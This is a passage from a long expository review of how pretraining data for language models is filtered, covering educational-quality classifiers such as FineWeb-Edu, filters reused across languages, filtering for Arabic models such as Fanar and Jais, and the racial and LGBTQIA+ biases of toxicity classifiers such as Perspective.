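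The researchers expected organisations, which can afford editors, to score higher than individuals, but nearly every filter gave individuals' pages higher scores, even within the same topic. Organisations' pages tend to be shorter and more repetitive. The preference for professional-sounding prose found in the school study therefore doesn't extend to everything that professionals publish.

The technique also affects how topics rank. The Wikipedia classifier and the Wikipedia language model shared a standard, but their rankings of the 50 topics had a correlation of only 0.38. Law ranked highest under the language model, while research ranked highest under the classifier.

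### A language model's idea of educational value

Newer filters such as FineWeb-Edu rely on a language model's ratings instead of a reference corpus. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), developers at the AI company Hugging Face had Llama 3 rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for their usefulness in teaching from primary school to grade school. A page earns its third point if it is coherent and "introduces key concepts relevant to school curricula". The highest marks require a clear style and nothing too complex for young pupils. The developers chose this level to avoid favouring highly technical pages. They did not name a country in the instructions, which left the choice of curriculum to Llama 3.

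Rating the whole web this way would cost too much, so a small classifier predicts the ratings. The developers kept pages with a predicted rating of at least 3, which reduced 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. They chose 3 because it best balanced results on knowledge tests with results on other tests. Developers have since built similar classifiers for many languages, and *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) compares several.

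Like the GPT-3 filter, the FineWeb-Edu filter does not screen out politics. The topic its developers labelled "History, Culture, Politics" takes up a larger share of FineWeb-Edu than of the unfiltered collection, while business, entertainment and travel take up less. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu might therefore learn about an election mainly from explanatory pages and less from arguments about it, though nobody measured this directly.

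The developers measured how well models trained on each version predicted other kinds of text, using perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. Filtering improved the prediction of scientific papers but raised perplexity on Reddit posts from 24 to 30. On tweets in White-aligned English it rose from 99 to 192, and on tweets in African American English from 247 to 575. The increase for African American English is larger both in absolute terms and in proportion, which fits the tiny share of African American English that Deas and colleagues counted in FineWeb-Edu.

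Perplexity also rose on text from nine misogynist communities, including forums for "incels", men who resent women for rejecting them. The filter is not instructed to remove hostile text, but it seems to remove some. According to *Apertus* (2025), the developers of this open multilingual model did not run their toxicity filter on FineWeb-Edu because they considered the educational filter selective enough.

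Newer classifiers, which score pages for educational value, still favor Wikipedia's style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, asked a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in that style while preserving their information, then scored both versions with three of these classifiers. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the other two gave larger increases. In a further test of the FineWeb-Edu classifier on 26 subject areas, the rewritten pages scored higher in every one.

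The paper gives inconsistent figures for the share of pages that would change from rejected to accepted under the FineWeb-Edu classifier, about 7 percent in one place and 6 percent in another. Both are large for a filter that keeps only about 9 percent of its text.

Part of the increase may be deserved. Llama 3 was explicitly instructed to reward coherent and well-organised writing, and a rewrite can make a muddled page easier to learn from. But Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that the ratings were generous. Master's students who rated 100 documents using the same instructions scored them 0.77 points lower on average than a newer version of Llama 3 did. The researchers had picked documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller.

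### What the benchmarks reward

In response, builders can make a strong case that the filters work. A small model trained on FineWeb-Edu answered 37 percent of questions correctly on MMLU, an exam-style test, compared with 33 percent for one trained on the unfiltered version. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the score rose from 46 to 57 percent. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) also found that quality classifiers generally improve benchmark results.

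Their explanation undermines the idea that the reference corpus is a model of good writing. The classifier's score depends on a ratio:

score = p(reference) / (p(reference) + p(web))

Here p(reference) is how common a kind of page is in the reference corpus, and p(web) is how common it is on the web. Suppose recipes make up 2 percent of the reference corpus and 4 percent of the web, while court judgments make up 0.1 percent and 0.01 percent. Recipes score 0.33 and judgments 0.91, even though recipes are twenty times as common in the reference corpus. A page can score low because pages like it are common on the web, even if they are also common in the reference corpus.

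The experiments supported this. As Nait Saada and colleagues made the filter stricter, their models usually did better on the benchmark, but past a certain point the models got worse at predicting the reference corpus itself. The researchers concluded that the method works mainly by removing bad text, and that developers should see it only as a way to align training data with their benchmarks.

The choice of benchmark matters a great deal. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a paper from Apple, selected web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions instead of by general quality. A model trained on pages selected for MMLU scored 53 percent on that test, while one trained on pages selected for HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, scored 29 percent on MMLU, little better than guessing among four answers.

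They also trained a model on pages selected for their similarity to Wikipedia. It averaged 55.9 percent across ten standard benchmarks, compared with 56.0 for a model trained on unfiltered pages. A model trained on pages similar to a mix of plain-language explanations from Reddit and AI-written answers averaged 60.2. Their method differs from GPT-3's classifier, so these results don't show that OpenAI's filter was useless, but they give little support for treating Wikipedia as the general standard of good text.

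The model trained on pages selected for all ten benchmarks together did best on those ten, but on 39 other tests it came third, behind one trained on pages chosen by an ordinary quality classifier. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. Text selected to match one group of seven tasks improved accuracy on them by 3.3 points over a random selection, while text selected to match three other tasks lowered it by 1.7.

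The ten benchmarks mostly test school science, general knowledge, common sense and the ability to follow a passage. None tests whether a model can interpret African American English, or whether people on both sides of the abortion debate would accept its account of their views. A filter could remove much of the text that helps a model do either of these things and still improve every score. FineWeb's developers acknowledge that they tested only on academic benchmarks, and that an evaluation closer to how people use language models might be more reliable.

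Stricter filtering doesn't always improve benchmark results either. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) varied α in a rule like GPT-3's and found that aggressive filtering made models worse at later tasks. The Apple researchers found that the best degree of filtering depends on scale. Their small models did best when trained on the top 3 percent of text, but they estimated that models trained with a thousand times as much computing power would do best with the top 30 percent. Developers of large models may therefore have a practical reason to keep more of the web, whatever they think about whose writing it contains.

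## Filters built on English and applied to other languages

FineWeb-Edu covers only English, but other developers have reused its rating instructions for dozens of languages. The instructions don't specify which country's school curriculum counts, in English or in any other language, so that depends on the rating model.

### From 511 English pages to 35 languages

Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025) describe one such pipeline, JQL, in *Judging Quality Across Languages*. They began with 511 English web pages from FineWeb-Edu's rated sample and asked people to rate them again. The 15 annotators had backgrounds in computer science, English studies, physics and mathematics, and they followed FineWeb-Edu's instructions. Some had misunderstood the task in a pilot, so the researchers trained them first. Three people rated each page, and a majority agreed on 78.5 percent of the pages. On a few pages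 the ratings differed by more than three points on a scale from 0 to 5, and after examining these pages the researchers concluded that their educational value was highly subjective.

They then machine-translated the pages into 35 European languages and gave each translation the rating of its English original. This assumes that a page is equally educational everywhere. That is probably true of a page about photosynthesis, but a page on how US states choose their judges is more useful to a civics class in Ohio than to one in Estonia.

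To choose the rating models, the researchers gave several language models the English instructions, had them write their assessments in English, and compared their ratings of the translated pages with the annotators' ratings. Versions of Google's Gemma, Mistral and Meta's Llama did best. These three then rated up to 500,000 ordinary web pages in each language, 14 million in all. This was the first step that used text people had written in those languages. The human ratings cover only translated English pages, so they can't be used to check how well the models judged this text.

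As with FineWeb-Edu, small classifiers then learned to predict the three models' ratings. They work from embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning and are similar for a sentence and its translation. A classifier can therefore score pages in a language it was never trained on, if the same features make a text educational in every language. Ali and colleagues checked this for Arabic, Thai and Chinese and found similar accuracy, but they again used translations of the English pages rather than pages originally written in those languages.

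The final filter keeps a page only if all three classifiers score it above a chosen percentile. Gemma's classifier gave higher scores than Llama's, but all three ranked pages in a similar order, with correlations above 0.87. Requiring agreement protects against a bias in one model, but not against a bias that all three share. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) found that independently built pipelines often keep the same pages and treats this agreement as a sign of quality, but it could also reflect a shared bias.

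The researchers compared the JQL filter with the simple rules used to filter FineWeb2, a multilingual corpus. Averaged over 13 languages, a lenient version of JQL kept 4.8 percent more text than those rules and raised benchmark results by about 4 percent. A stricter version kept 15.8 percent less text and raised them by about 7 percent. The benchmarks were multilingual versions of three English tests, MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC, so both the filter and the benchmarks had English origins. For Arabic, Thai and Chinese, the researchers used tests chosen for each language, and the filter still did well. They list the translated ratings as a limitation and explain that rating pages by hand in every language was not feasible.

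### Sports reports, psalms and school news

FineWeb2-HQ, a filtered corpus in 20 languages, relies on examples of good text instead of ratings. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues extended this method in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*. They assume that quality can be measured by how informative and logically coherent a text is, and is not a matter of taste. Their good examples include exam questions, conversations with AI assistants and text based on Wikipedia, and their bad examples are random web pages. Much of the good text seems to be the same in every language. One source, the Aya Collection, supplies 3,572,365 examples in each of 20 languages, from Icelandic to Khmer, presumably because the examples are translations of the same originals.

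A classifier trained only on Nordic languages ranked French pages much as a French classifier did, with a correlation of 0.88. A small model trained on the pages the Nordic classifier chose averaged 41.5 percent on French tests, compared with 40.9 percent for the French classifier's choice and 39.5 percent for unfiltered text. The first two scores are too close to separate, since drawing a different random sample of examples moved the French result by 0.8 points. Turki and colleagues also say they can't tell whether the classifiers detect quality or only layout features that Wikipedia pages and AI training data share in every language.

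The researchers looked at the French pages whose rank changed most from one classifier to another. Under a classifier trained on other Romance languages but not French, a news report about a French sprinter reaching a world championship semi-final fell 304 million places, while a psalm rose 333 million. The researchers think filtering across languages favours encyclopaedic text over ordinary reporting. In a separate experiment, they used fluent pages with middling scores as the bad examples. One page carried a French primary school's news about pupil numbers and a newspaper collection. They describe the page as flawlessly written but local and soon out of date. All these pages illustrate extremes, so they don't show how much local news such filters remove overall.

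*Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) rated pages on a six-level scale from most local, such as regional notices, to most universal, such as mathematics. Reference and educational material made up 72 percent of the most universal category. The most local category was more mixed, with news and editorials making up 26 percent. Keeping only universal text narrowed models' knowledge, as measured by tests covering law, social science and regional history. An educational filter has a different aim, but it probably favours many of the same pages.

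Turki and colleagues' Arabic results may show a loss of this kind. On Include, a test of regional knowledge, a model trained on unfiltered Arabic scored 30.3 percent, and one trained on text chosen by the Arabic classifier scored 26.8 percent. But another random sample of examples gave 28.4 percent, and a classifier trained on many languages together gave 30.4. The Arabic test has only about 550 questions, so the drop could be chance, and Include scores in French, Spanish and Chinese rose after filtering. More clearly, the Arabic classifier brought no overall benefit, since it discarded 44 percent of the data and the average score was 37.1 percent with or without it.

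### Too little text to begin with

English makes up 46 percent of the documents in Common Crawl and Arabic about 0.5 percent, although more than 400 million people speak Arabic. Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) cite these figures in *Fanar* to explain why they built an Arabic model in Qatar. At those shares, Common Crawl has about 92 English documents for every Arabic one. A filter that deleted a fifth of the Arabic documents and none of the English ones would raise the ratio to about 115 to one. The shortage of Arabic text therefore affects the overall balance far more than such a filter would, though a filter can still change which Arabic views remain.

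Because Arabic text is in short supply, the Fanar team also machine-translated English books, scientific papers and encyclopaedia articles. These translations supplied 49 billion of Fanar's 410 billion Arabic tokens, or 12 percent.

Filtered corpora can also differ for reasons other than the filter. *propella-1* (2026) compared FineWeb2 text in six European languages, all processed through the same pipeline, and found different amounts of commercial and educational text. It attributes this mainly to differences in the web content available in each language.

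### Western answers in value surveys

The World Values Survey asks people in dozens of countries about religion, family, politics and morality. Researchers ask language models its multiple-choice questions and compare the answers with those of each country's population. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a comparison, based on a related set of surveys, in which five of OpenAI's GPT models answered most like people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries, even when the prompt specified another culture. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that models match the opinions of only a few countries well, though writing the prompt in another language can change their answers considerably.

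These surveys test finished models, whose answers depend on much more than filtering. Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues (2025), in *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn't Be This Way*, separate knowledge bias, which comes from the pretraining data, from alignment bias, which comes from the later training that shapes a model's answers. Alignment bias has some support as an explanation. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* cites evidence that later training plays a decisive part, and *The Alignment Veto* (2025) argues that safety training suppresses cultural knowledge. If so, a model may have learned from its pretraining data how most Jordanians would answer a question and still answer differently.

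The lean also varies by subject. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that the political position that models treat as neutral shifts with the language of the prompt, but the direction depends on the topic. With only 16 languages, the researchers could not distinguish a link to broad cultural blocs, such as Western or Islamic countries, from chance.

No experiment in this literature isolates filtering as a cause of models' Western answers. To do that, researchers would need to train two models on equal amounts of text in the same languages, filtering the text for only one, and then give both the same later training and the same survey questions. Turki and colleagues trained suitable pairs of models but tested them only on benchmarks.

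### Arabic models built to local norms

Qatar's Ministry of Communications and Information Technology sponsored Fanar so that the country would have AI technology of its own. The developers, at the Qatar Computing Research Institute, adjusted many common filtering rules to suit Arabic. One rule, which required at least three paragraphs of 200 characters each, would have rejected an Arabic article they considered good. They set their own cut-offs by sorting pages into bands by score and reading a hundred from each band.

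Abbas and colleagues kept other parts of the English method. They gave Qwen, a language model developed in China, a slightly modified version of FineWeb-Edu's instructions and had it rate a million Arabic pages. They then trained a classifier on those ratings and used it to remove pages with either of the two lowest scores, about 20 percent of the data, from the later rounds of training. This cut-off is far milder than FineWeb-Edu's. They report that the low-scoring pages included advertisements and adult content that earlier filters had missed.

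Another of Fanar's filters measured how well a small model trained on Wikipedia's Modern Standard Arabic could predict each text, and dropped the least predictable 5 percent. Modern Standard Arabic is the formal language of news and schools, and nobody speaks it natively. Text in Moroccan or Iraqi dialect is probably harder for such a model to predict, so the filter may have removed more of it, but the developers don't report removal rates by dialect. They also used an automatic detector to remove offensive, profane and adult text. It is unknown whether the detector also removed pages on sexual health or gay life, as the adult list did in French.

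In the United Arab Emirates, the developers of Jais loosened their filters for the second version. According to *Jais 2* (2026), the first pipeline rejected a page that contained even a little noise, such as stray symbols, while the new one rejects a page only if most of it is noise. The developers also added about 600 million tokens in 17 dialects, equal to 0.1 percent of the model's Arabic text, and religious texts with interpretations, which experts reviewed entry by entry. The choice of experts affects which interpretations are included, since Sunni and Shia scholars would not approve all the same ones.

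The Jais developers describe no filter that removes political views from the pretraining corpus. They introduce local norms in later training, through 66,000 artificial questions and answers on "regional risks" such as repression, minorities, migrant labour and revolutions. Under the instructions, answers about sovereignty disputes should be balanced and fairly represent the country's legal and historical claims. Answers about social inequality should mention government programmes where relevant, but also validate marginalised people's views if data support them. The model must refuse if it can't follow the instructions safely.

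The Jais team tested the result on a benchmark whose regional questions came from 22 native Arabic speakers. For regional disputes, one criterion is whether an answer would "confirm the country's narrative", which a fair account of a minority's claim to self-rule could fail to do. For social issues, one criterion is whether an answer avoids criticising any group's customs, so a woman's objection to a marriage custom could fail. The benchmark does assess answers from both a governmental and an oppositional perspective, and the team changed one criterion so that unbiased answers, as well as refusals, count as safe.

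The developers also wrote a safety prompt, an instruction that the model receives with every question. The Arabic version, unlike the English one, tells the model to stay completely neutral on political and cultural subjects and to give short, general answers that name no parties or points of view. Someone who asks in Arabic about a protest movement may therefore learn less about what the protesters want than someone who asks in English.

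In *FanarGuard*, Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar (2025) describe a guardrail they built for Fanar that scores answers for both safety and fit with Arab norms. They drew up its list of sensitive topics from conversations in which users had complained that an answer violated those norms, then expanded it. The topics include gender roles, religion and the representation of minorities. Language models scored the training examples for cultural fit, and each example received the lowest score that any model gave it. In testing, the guardrail's scores differed from human annotators' scores by 0.79 points on average, about as much as the annotators differed from one another.

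Fatehkia and colleagues say they aimed for norms widely recognised in Arab societies and did not try to model differences between communities. Religious minorities, gay people and women who reject traditional roles are the most likely to disagree with such norms, though nobody has measured how the guardrail treats their views. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) found a related problem in models tuned to match national survey answers. The models became less diverse and risked marginalising groups within a country.

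Saudi Arabia's ALLaM relied more on institutions. *ALLaM* (2024) reports that the developers worked with subject experts and local institutes for language, history and politics to find Arabic sources for the model's later training, and also added examples machine-translated from English.

Some developers rewrite text instead of deleting it. *Alignment at Pre-training! Towards Native Alignment for Arabic LLMs* (2024) argues that Arabic text is too scarce to throw away, even when it conflicts with the values a developer wants. The researchers had GPT-4 produce 10,000 example rewrites, trained a small Qwen model on them, and used that model to rewrite 10 billion tokens. Removal rates don't include these changes, because a page can stay in the corpus after rewriting has removed its author's opinion.

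## Toxicity classifiers trained on crowd workers' judgements

To remove offensive pages like those Fanar's detector targeted, developers working in English often use a toxicity classifier trained on people's ratings. The best known is Perspective, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study it. In 29 of them, researchers used it to filter training data.

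Perspective was still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December as its last day. Jigsaw says demand for a standalone tool has fallen. The ratings will outlast the service, because Jigsaw published large sets of them and other developers have trained classifiers on them. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a paper on queer slang, mentions that one of these classifiers is part of the filtering pipeline for Dolma, an open training corpus.

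### From a rating to a deletion

Developers start with comments from websites. Perspective grew out of a collaboration with Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, and Jigsaw's *Research* page mentions a later set of about two million comments from the platform Civil Comments. Annotators mark each comment as very toxic, toxic, not toxic or unsure, and developers average the answers. If four out of ten annotators mark "Did you even read the article, genius?" as toxic, its label is 0.4. A model learns to predict these averages for new text, and a developer deletes every document that scores above a cut-off, such as 0.5.

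Hartmann and colleagues found problems at several of these steps. Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion. But its rating scheme required only one of these properties, so annotators could mark a comment as toxic for rudeness alone. Jigsaw did not document who the annotators were. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, or roughly 80 words, a limit the published documentation doesn't mention. This hardly matters for short comments, but a developer who submitted a whole web page would get a score for only its opening paragraph.

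The scores are also easy to misread. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, treat a score as the probability that a text is toxic. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw scaled the scores on a collection in which half the texts were toxic. If the toxic and harmless texts in another collection resemble those in Jigsaw's, the probability there is

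P(toxic) = s × r / (s × r + (1 − s) × (1 − r))

where s is the score and r is the share of texts in the new collection that are toxic. With a score of 0.7, the probability is 70 percent if half the texts are toxic, but only 2.3 percent if one in a hundred is. A cut-off that works well on a hostile comment section could therefore delete mostly harmless pages from a web corpus.

Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without announcing every change. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, and the number labelled toxic fell by 49 percent. A developer using the same cut-off in different years might delete very different amounts of text.

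### Tweets in African American English

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) traced a bias from crowd workers' ratings into the models trained on them. They estimated the dialect of each tweet in two labelled collections, one of 25,000 tweets and one of 100,000, with the classifier that Dodge and colleagues later used on C4. The estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English correlated with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection (0.42) and with the label "abusive" in the larger one (0.35).

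These correlations alone don't prove that the workers were biased. The smaller collection came from a search for tweets containing terms from a hate speech database, which may have turned up ruder tweets from some groups than from others. The classifiers' mistakes are better evidence. Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on tweets it had not seen. Among tweets that the workers had not labelled "offensive", the first classifier gave that label to 46 percent of those in African American English and 9 percent of those in White-aligned English. Among tweets that the workers had not labelled "abusive", the second gave that label to 26 percent of those in African American English and 4.5 percent of those in White-aligned English. Not all these tweets were harmless, since the workers had labelled some of them as hate speech or, in the larger collection, as spam.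 But the classifiers' labels contradicted the workers', so the classifiers had added errors to any bias already in those labels.

The researchers also ran both classifiers on tweets by survey participants who had stated their race, so this test did not rely on the dialect classifier. The classifiers were about 1.5 times as likely to label tweets by African American participants "offensive" or "abusive" as they were tweets by white participants. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found racial bias in classifiers trained on five collections of tweets.

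Perspective's scores correlated with African American English at 0.31 and 0.45 in the two labelled collections, but at only 0.06 in 100,000 random tweets.

### What annotators' beliefs predict

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, tested whether people's beliefs predict their ratings. They asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people, five were in African American English and five contained swearing. The participants then answered questions about their politics and attitudes, including a set that measured racist beliefs, such as denying that racial inequality exists.

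Participants who scored higher on racist beliefs tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less racist (r = −0.57). Differences in these scores account for about a third of the variation in ratings between participants. Conservatives also rated the posts as less racist than liberals did.

For the posts in African American English, the correlation between raters' racist beliefs and how racist they rated the posts was only 0.09, so those beliefs account for less than 1 percent of the variation in ratings. No belief or identity the researchers measured predicted how offensive people found these posts. The results for the two kinds of post differ greatly in size, but the paper's abstract presents them side by side.

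A second study, with 173 annotators and 571 posts, collected ratings more the way developers usually do. Its posts in African American English could contain swear words and slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed. Conservatives rated these posts as somewhat more offensive and more racist than liberals did. The gap in racism ratings was larger for posts containing the form of the n-word that many Black speakers have reclaimed.

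The researchers expected white annotators to judge African American English more harshly than Black annotators did, but found no difference in either study. The first study had only about 80 Black participants, which may have been too few to detect a small difference. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that recruiting more Black annotators would remove the bias by itself.

In a pilot comparison, Perspective's scores for posts in African American English correlated more strongly with racism ratings from people who believe in one correct English than with ratings from people who don't (a difference in correlation of 0.14). For anti-Black posts, the scores seemed to correlate more strongly with ratings from people with more racist beliefs, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.056).

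### A greeting between friends

Sap and colleagues' 2019 paper compares Perspective's toxicity scores for two greetings that speakers of African American English understand as harmless. "What's up, bro!" scored 7 percent. A version that began with "Wussup" and used the reclaimed form of the n-word in place of "bro" scored 90 percent.

Suppose the second greeting appears 100 times in a corpus, 90 times between friends and 10 times from strangers mocking a Black person. The classifier gives the same two words the same score, so any cut-off deletes or keeps all 100. The filter deletes 90 friendly greetings if the score is high because annotators imagined a stranger speaking, and keeps 10 insults if the score is low because they imagined a friend. More careful annotators can't solve this, because the words alone don't show who is speaking to whom. A longer passage might show this, for example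 if the next line is an affectionate reply.

Other mistakes are easier to fix. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6 percent and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in African American English, 95 percent. The second sentence is unlikely to be an attack on anyone, whatever the speaker or setting, so annotators who know the dialect could correct its label.

Even the speaker's identity doesn't settle every case. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, recruited 21 annotators from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities to judge posts containing a slur against a group they belonged to. When told to assume that the author was also a member, the annotators agreed only slightly more than chance about whether to report a post as hate speech (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). For two of the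 three slurs, Perspective's scores fitted the annotators' answers better when the annotators assumed that an outsider had written the post.

### Less abuse, and worse prediction of some groups' text

The case for filtering is that abuse often targets minorities, and a model trained on abusive text can produce more of it. Welbl and colleagues tested how much filtering helps by training 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4 after removing documents that Perspective scored above one of three cut-offs. For each prompt, they generated 25 continuations and checked whether Perspective scored at least one of them above 0.5.

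| Treatment | Share of C4 kept | Toxic continuation after a toxic prompt | Toxic continuation after a non-toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 87% | 44% |
| Delete documents above 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% |
| Delete documents above 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% |
| Delete documents above 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% |
| Keep all documents, check the output | 100% | 31% | 5% |

Filtering clearly reduced toxic output, but it also removed a lot of text. Perspective scored only 0.6 percent of C4's documents at 0.5 or more, so it rated over 99 percent of the documents that the strictest filter deleted as more likely harmless than toxic.

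Perspective both filtered the data and graded the results here. Hartmann and colleagues object to this practice because the grades can't reveal errors that the filter shares. However, human raters also saw an improvement. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average toxicity rating fell from 0.11 to 0.02 for output from prompts in African American English, and from 0.10 to 0.04 for output from prompts in White-aligned English. With 100 samples for each model and dialect, both changes are uncertain, but there is no sign that speakers of African American English miss out on the benefit.

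The filtered models were worse at predicting text, and the decline was greater for some kinds of text than others. Perplexity on tweets in African American English was already about twice that on tweets in White-aligned English, and filtering widened the gap. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actors and actresses equally well, while the filtered models did worse on those about actresses. Among the ethnic groups tested, text about Hispanic Americans had been the easiest to predict, and filtering worsened predictions for it the most. The model trained with the strictest filter predicted C4 about as well as an unfiltered model with less than a third as many parameters.

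The last row of the table weakens the case for deleting training text. The researchers removed nothing from C4 and instead used a separate classifier to choose the least toxic of up to four outputs. This reduced toxic output more than the strictest filter did. That classifier was also trained on Civil Comments and may share Perspective's biases, but a developer can replace it without retraining the language model.

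Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested four methods of making GPT-2 less toxic, all based on Civil Comments ratings. Only one, further training on comments rated non-toxic, resembles data filtering. The others steer or select the model's output. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Another, at an extreme setting, raised the ratio of perplexity on African American English to perplexity on White-aligned English from about 3 to almost 400. The study is therefore good evidence that the ratings are biased, but only indirect evidence about filters.

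Classifiers can also fail the targets of abuse by not detecting it. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and its English equivalent at 0.97.

### Attempts to correct the errors

Jigsaw found that its own Perspective classifier rated harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) explains that words for a group become false signs of toxicity when they appear too often in the abusive training examples. Jigsaw published the problem and held a public competition to solve it, but later studies still found that Perspective flagged LGBTQIA+ content disproportionately. *SLAyiNG* cites similar results for Detoxify, an open classifier trained on Jigsaw's competition data. On posts with queer slurs, Detoxify's F1 score, which falls with both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.59 when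 the author was outside the group and 0.25 when the author belonged to it.

Better instructions can improve the labels. For a 2019 paper, Sap and colleagues had crowd workers rate 1,351 tweets. Without extra information, workers said that 42.5 percent of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. This fell to 33 percent when workers were told the tweet's likely dialect, and to 30 percent when they were told the author's likely race. The instructions also explained that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, so some workers may simply have followed the hint. The researchers did not train a classifier on the new labels, so the experiment doesn't show how much they would improve a filter.

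Another approach gives the classifier information about the author. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) describes a system that estimates from a tweet and its author's profile whether the author is LGBTQ+, then uses the estimate to detect reclaimed slurs in Italian and Spanish. It did about as well as a classifier without this step. Most web pages have no author profile, and inferring people's sexuality across a whole corpus would create a serious privacy problem.

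The newest classifiers are large language models that follow a written policy. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight of them, four built for moderation and four for general use, on 300 posts containing slurs. Agreement with the majority of community annotators was low (Cohen's kappa between −0.10 and 0.30). It was lowest on posts containing the n-word, for which nearly every system did worse than chance. One moderation model, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, though its developers designed it for requests to chatbots, not social media posts.

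Chance and Chang then added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. This raised F1 for four systems and lowered it for two, while the other two could not take such instructions. Google's ShieldGemma improved most, from 0.45 to 0.64, but mainly by becoming more lenient towards both reclaimed and hateful posts.

The general-purpose models in this test date from 2024 or earlier, and the much stronger models of late 2026 may do better. The low agreement is also partly due to disagreement among the annotators. The posts and labels came from the study by Chance and colleagues, in which members of the same community often disagreed with one another.

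## Two audits of several filters at once

Developers can remove harmful text with a word list, a toxicity classifier or several other methods, and their choice affects which people the corpus loses. Two related audits compared several filters by running them on the same web pages. For the earlier audit, Stranisci and Hardmeier also surveyed what developers disclose about their filters.

### What developers disclose

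Stranisci and Hardmeier collected 55 technical reports, mostly on models that ranked well on public leaderboards, and searched them for passages about filtering, bias and toxic text. They sorted the methods into eight strategies. Four filter text using word lists, blocklists of web addresses, quality classifiers or toxicity classifiers. Two choose sources instead of filtering them. The developers of BERT, an early language model, used only Wikipedia and a collection of books, while others started from pages that Reddit users had recommended. Another involves people directly. For the open model BLOOM, researchers held events where language-technology communities listed websites worth collecting. The last strategy is to apply a company's own safety policy. Google's report on Gemini mentions removing harmful content "based on our policies".

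The reports on ten of the roughly 37 models in the survey, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, mention no filter for harmful text, though the developers may still have used one. Two of the ten, Alpaca and Zephyr, are further-trained versions of other developers' models, so the developers of these two had no pretraining corpus to filter.

To reproduce a filter, an outsider needs the scripts and preferably the data from before and after filtering. Most developers don't release the scripts. C4 is available both with and without its filtering, and the developers of Dolma and RedPajama, another open corpus, also published their methods. The report on Google's Gemma has only a short passage on filtering, which mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers". Stranisci and Hardmeier describe a brief period of openness after 2021, when criticism of web-scale training data was at its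 height, followed by a loss of interest as developers turned to safety measures applied after training. Their survey stops at models from 2024, so it doesn't cover more detailed recent reports such as the one on Olmo 3.

### Seven filters and the people they remove

For their experiment, Stranisci and Hardmeier took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from Common Crawl's August 2024 snapshot. They used software to find people's names, then matched the names to a database of 10.8 million people to get each person's gender, origin and occupation. They had built the database mainly from Wikidata, a structured companion to Wikipedia. They use "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and for minorities such as African Americans. On average, a sample had 128,000 mentions of people, and 79 percent of those were of men.

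They then applied seven filters and calculated the share of each group's mentions that each filter removed.

| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list, as in C4 | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
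| profanity-check, as in The Pile | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
| Quality classifier, Reddit-linked pages | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

The Shutterstock list removed mentions of Western women almost twice as often as mentions of Western men, while both quality classifiers removed mentions of men more often. Occupations partly explain the first result. Among the Western women whose mentions were removed by the word lists and toxicity classifiers, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which isn't among the five most common for Western women in the samples. The men whose mentions were removed had much the same occupations as the men in the samples overall. A developer who wants to exclude pornography might accept this loss, and Stranisci and Hardmeier say it isn't necessarily harmful.

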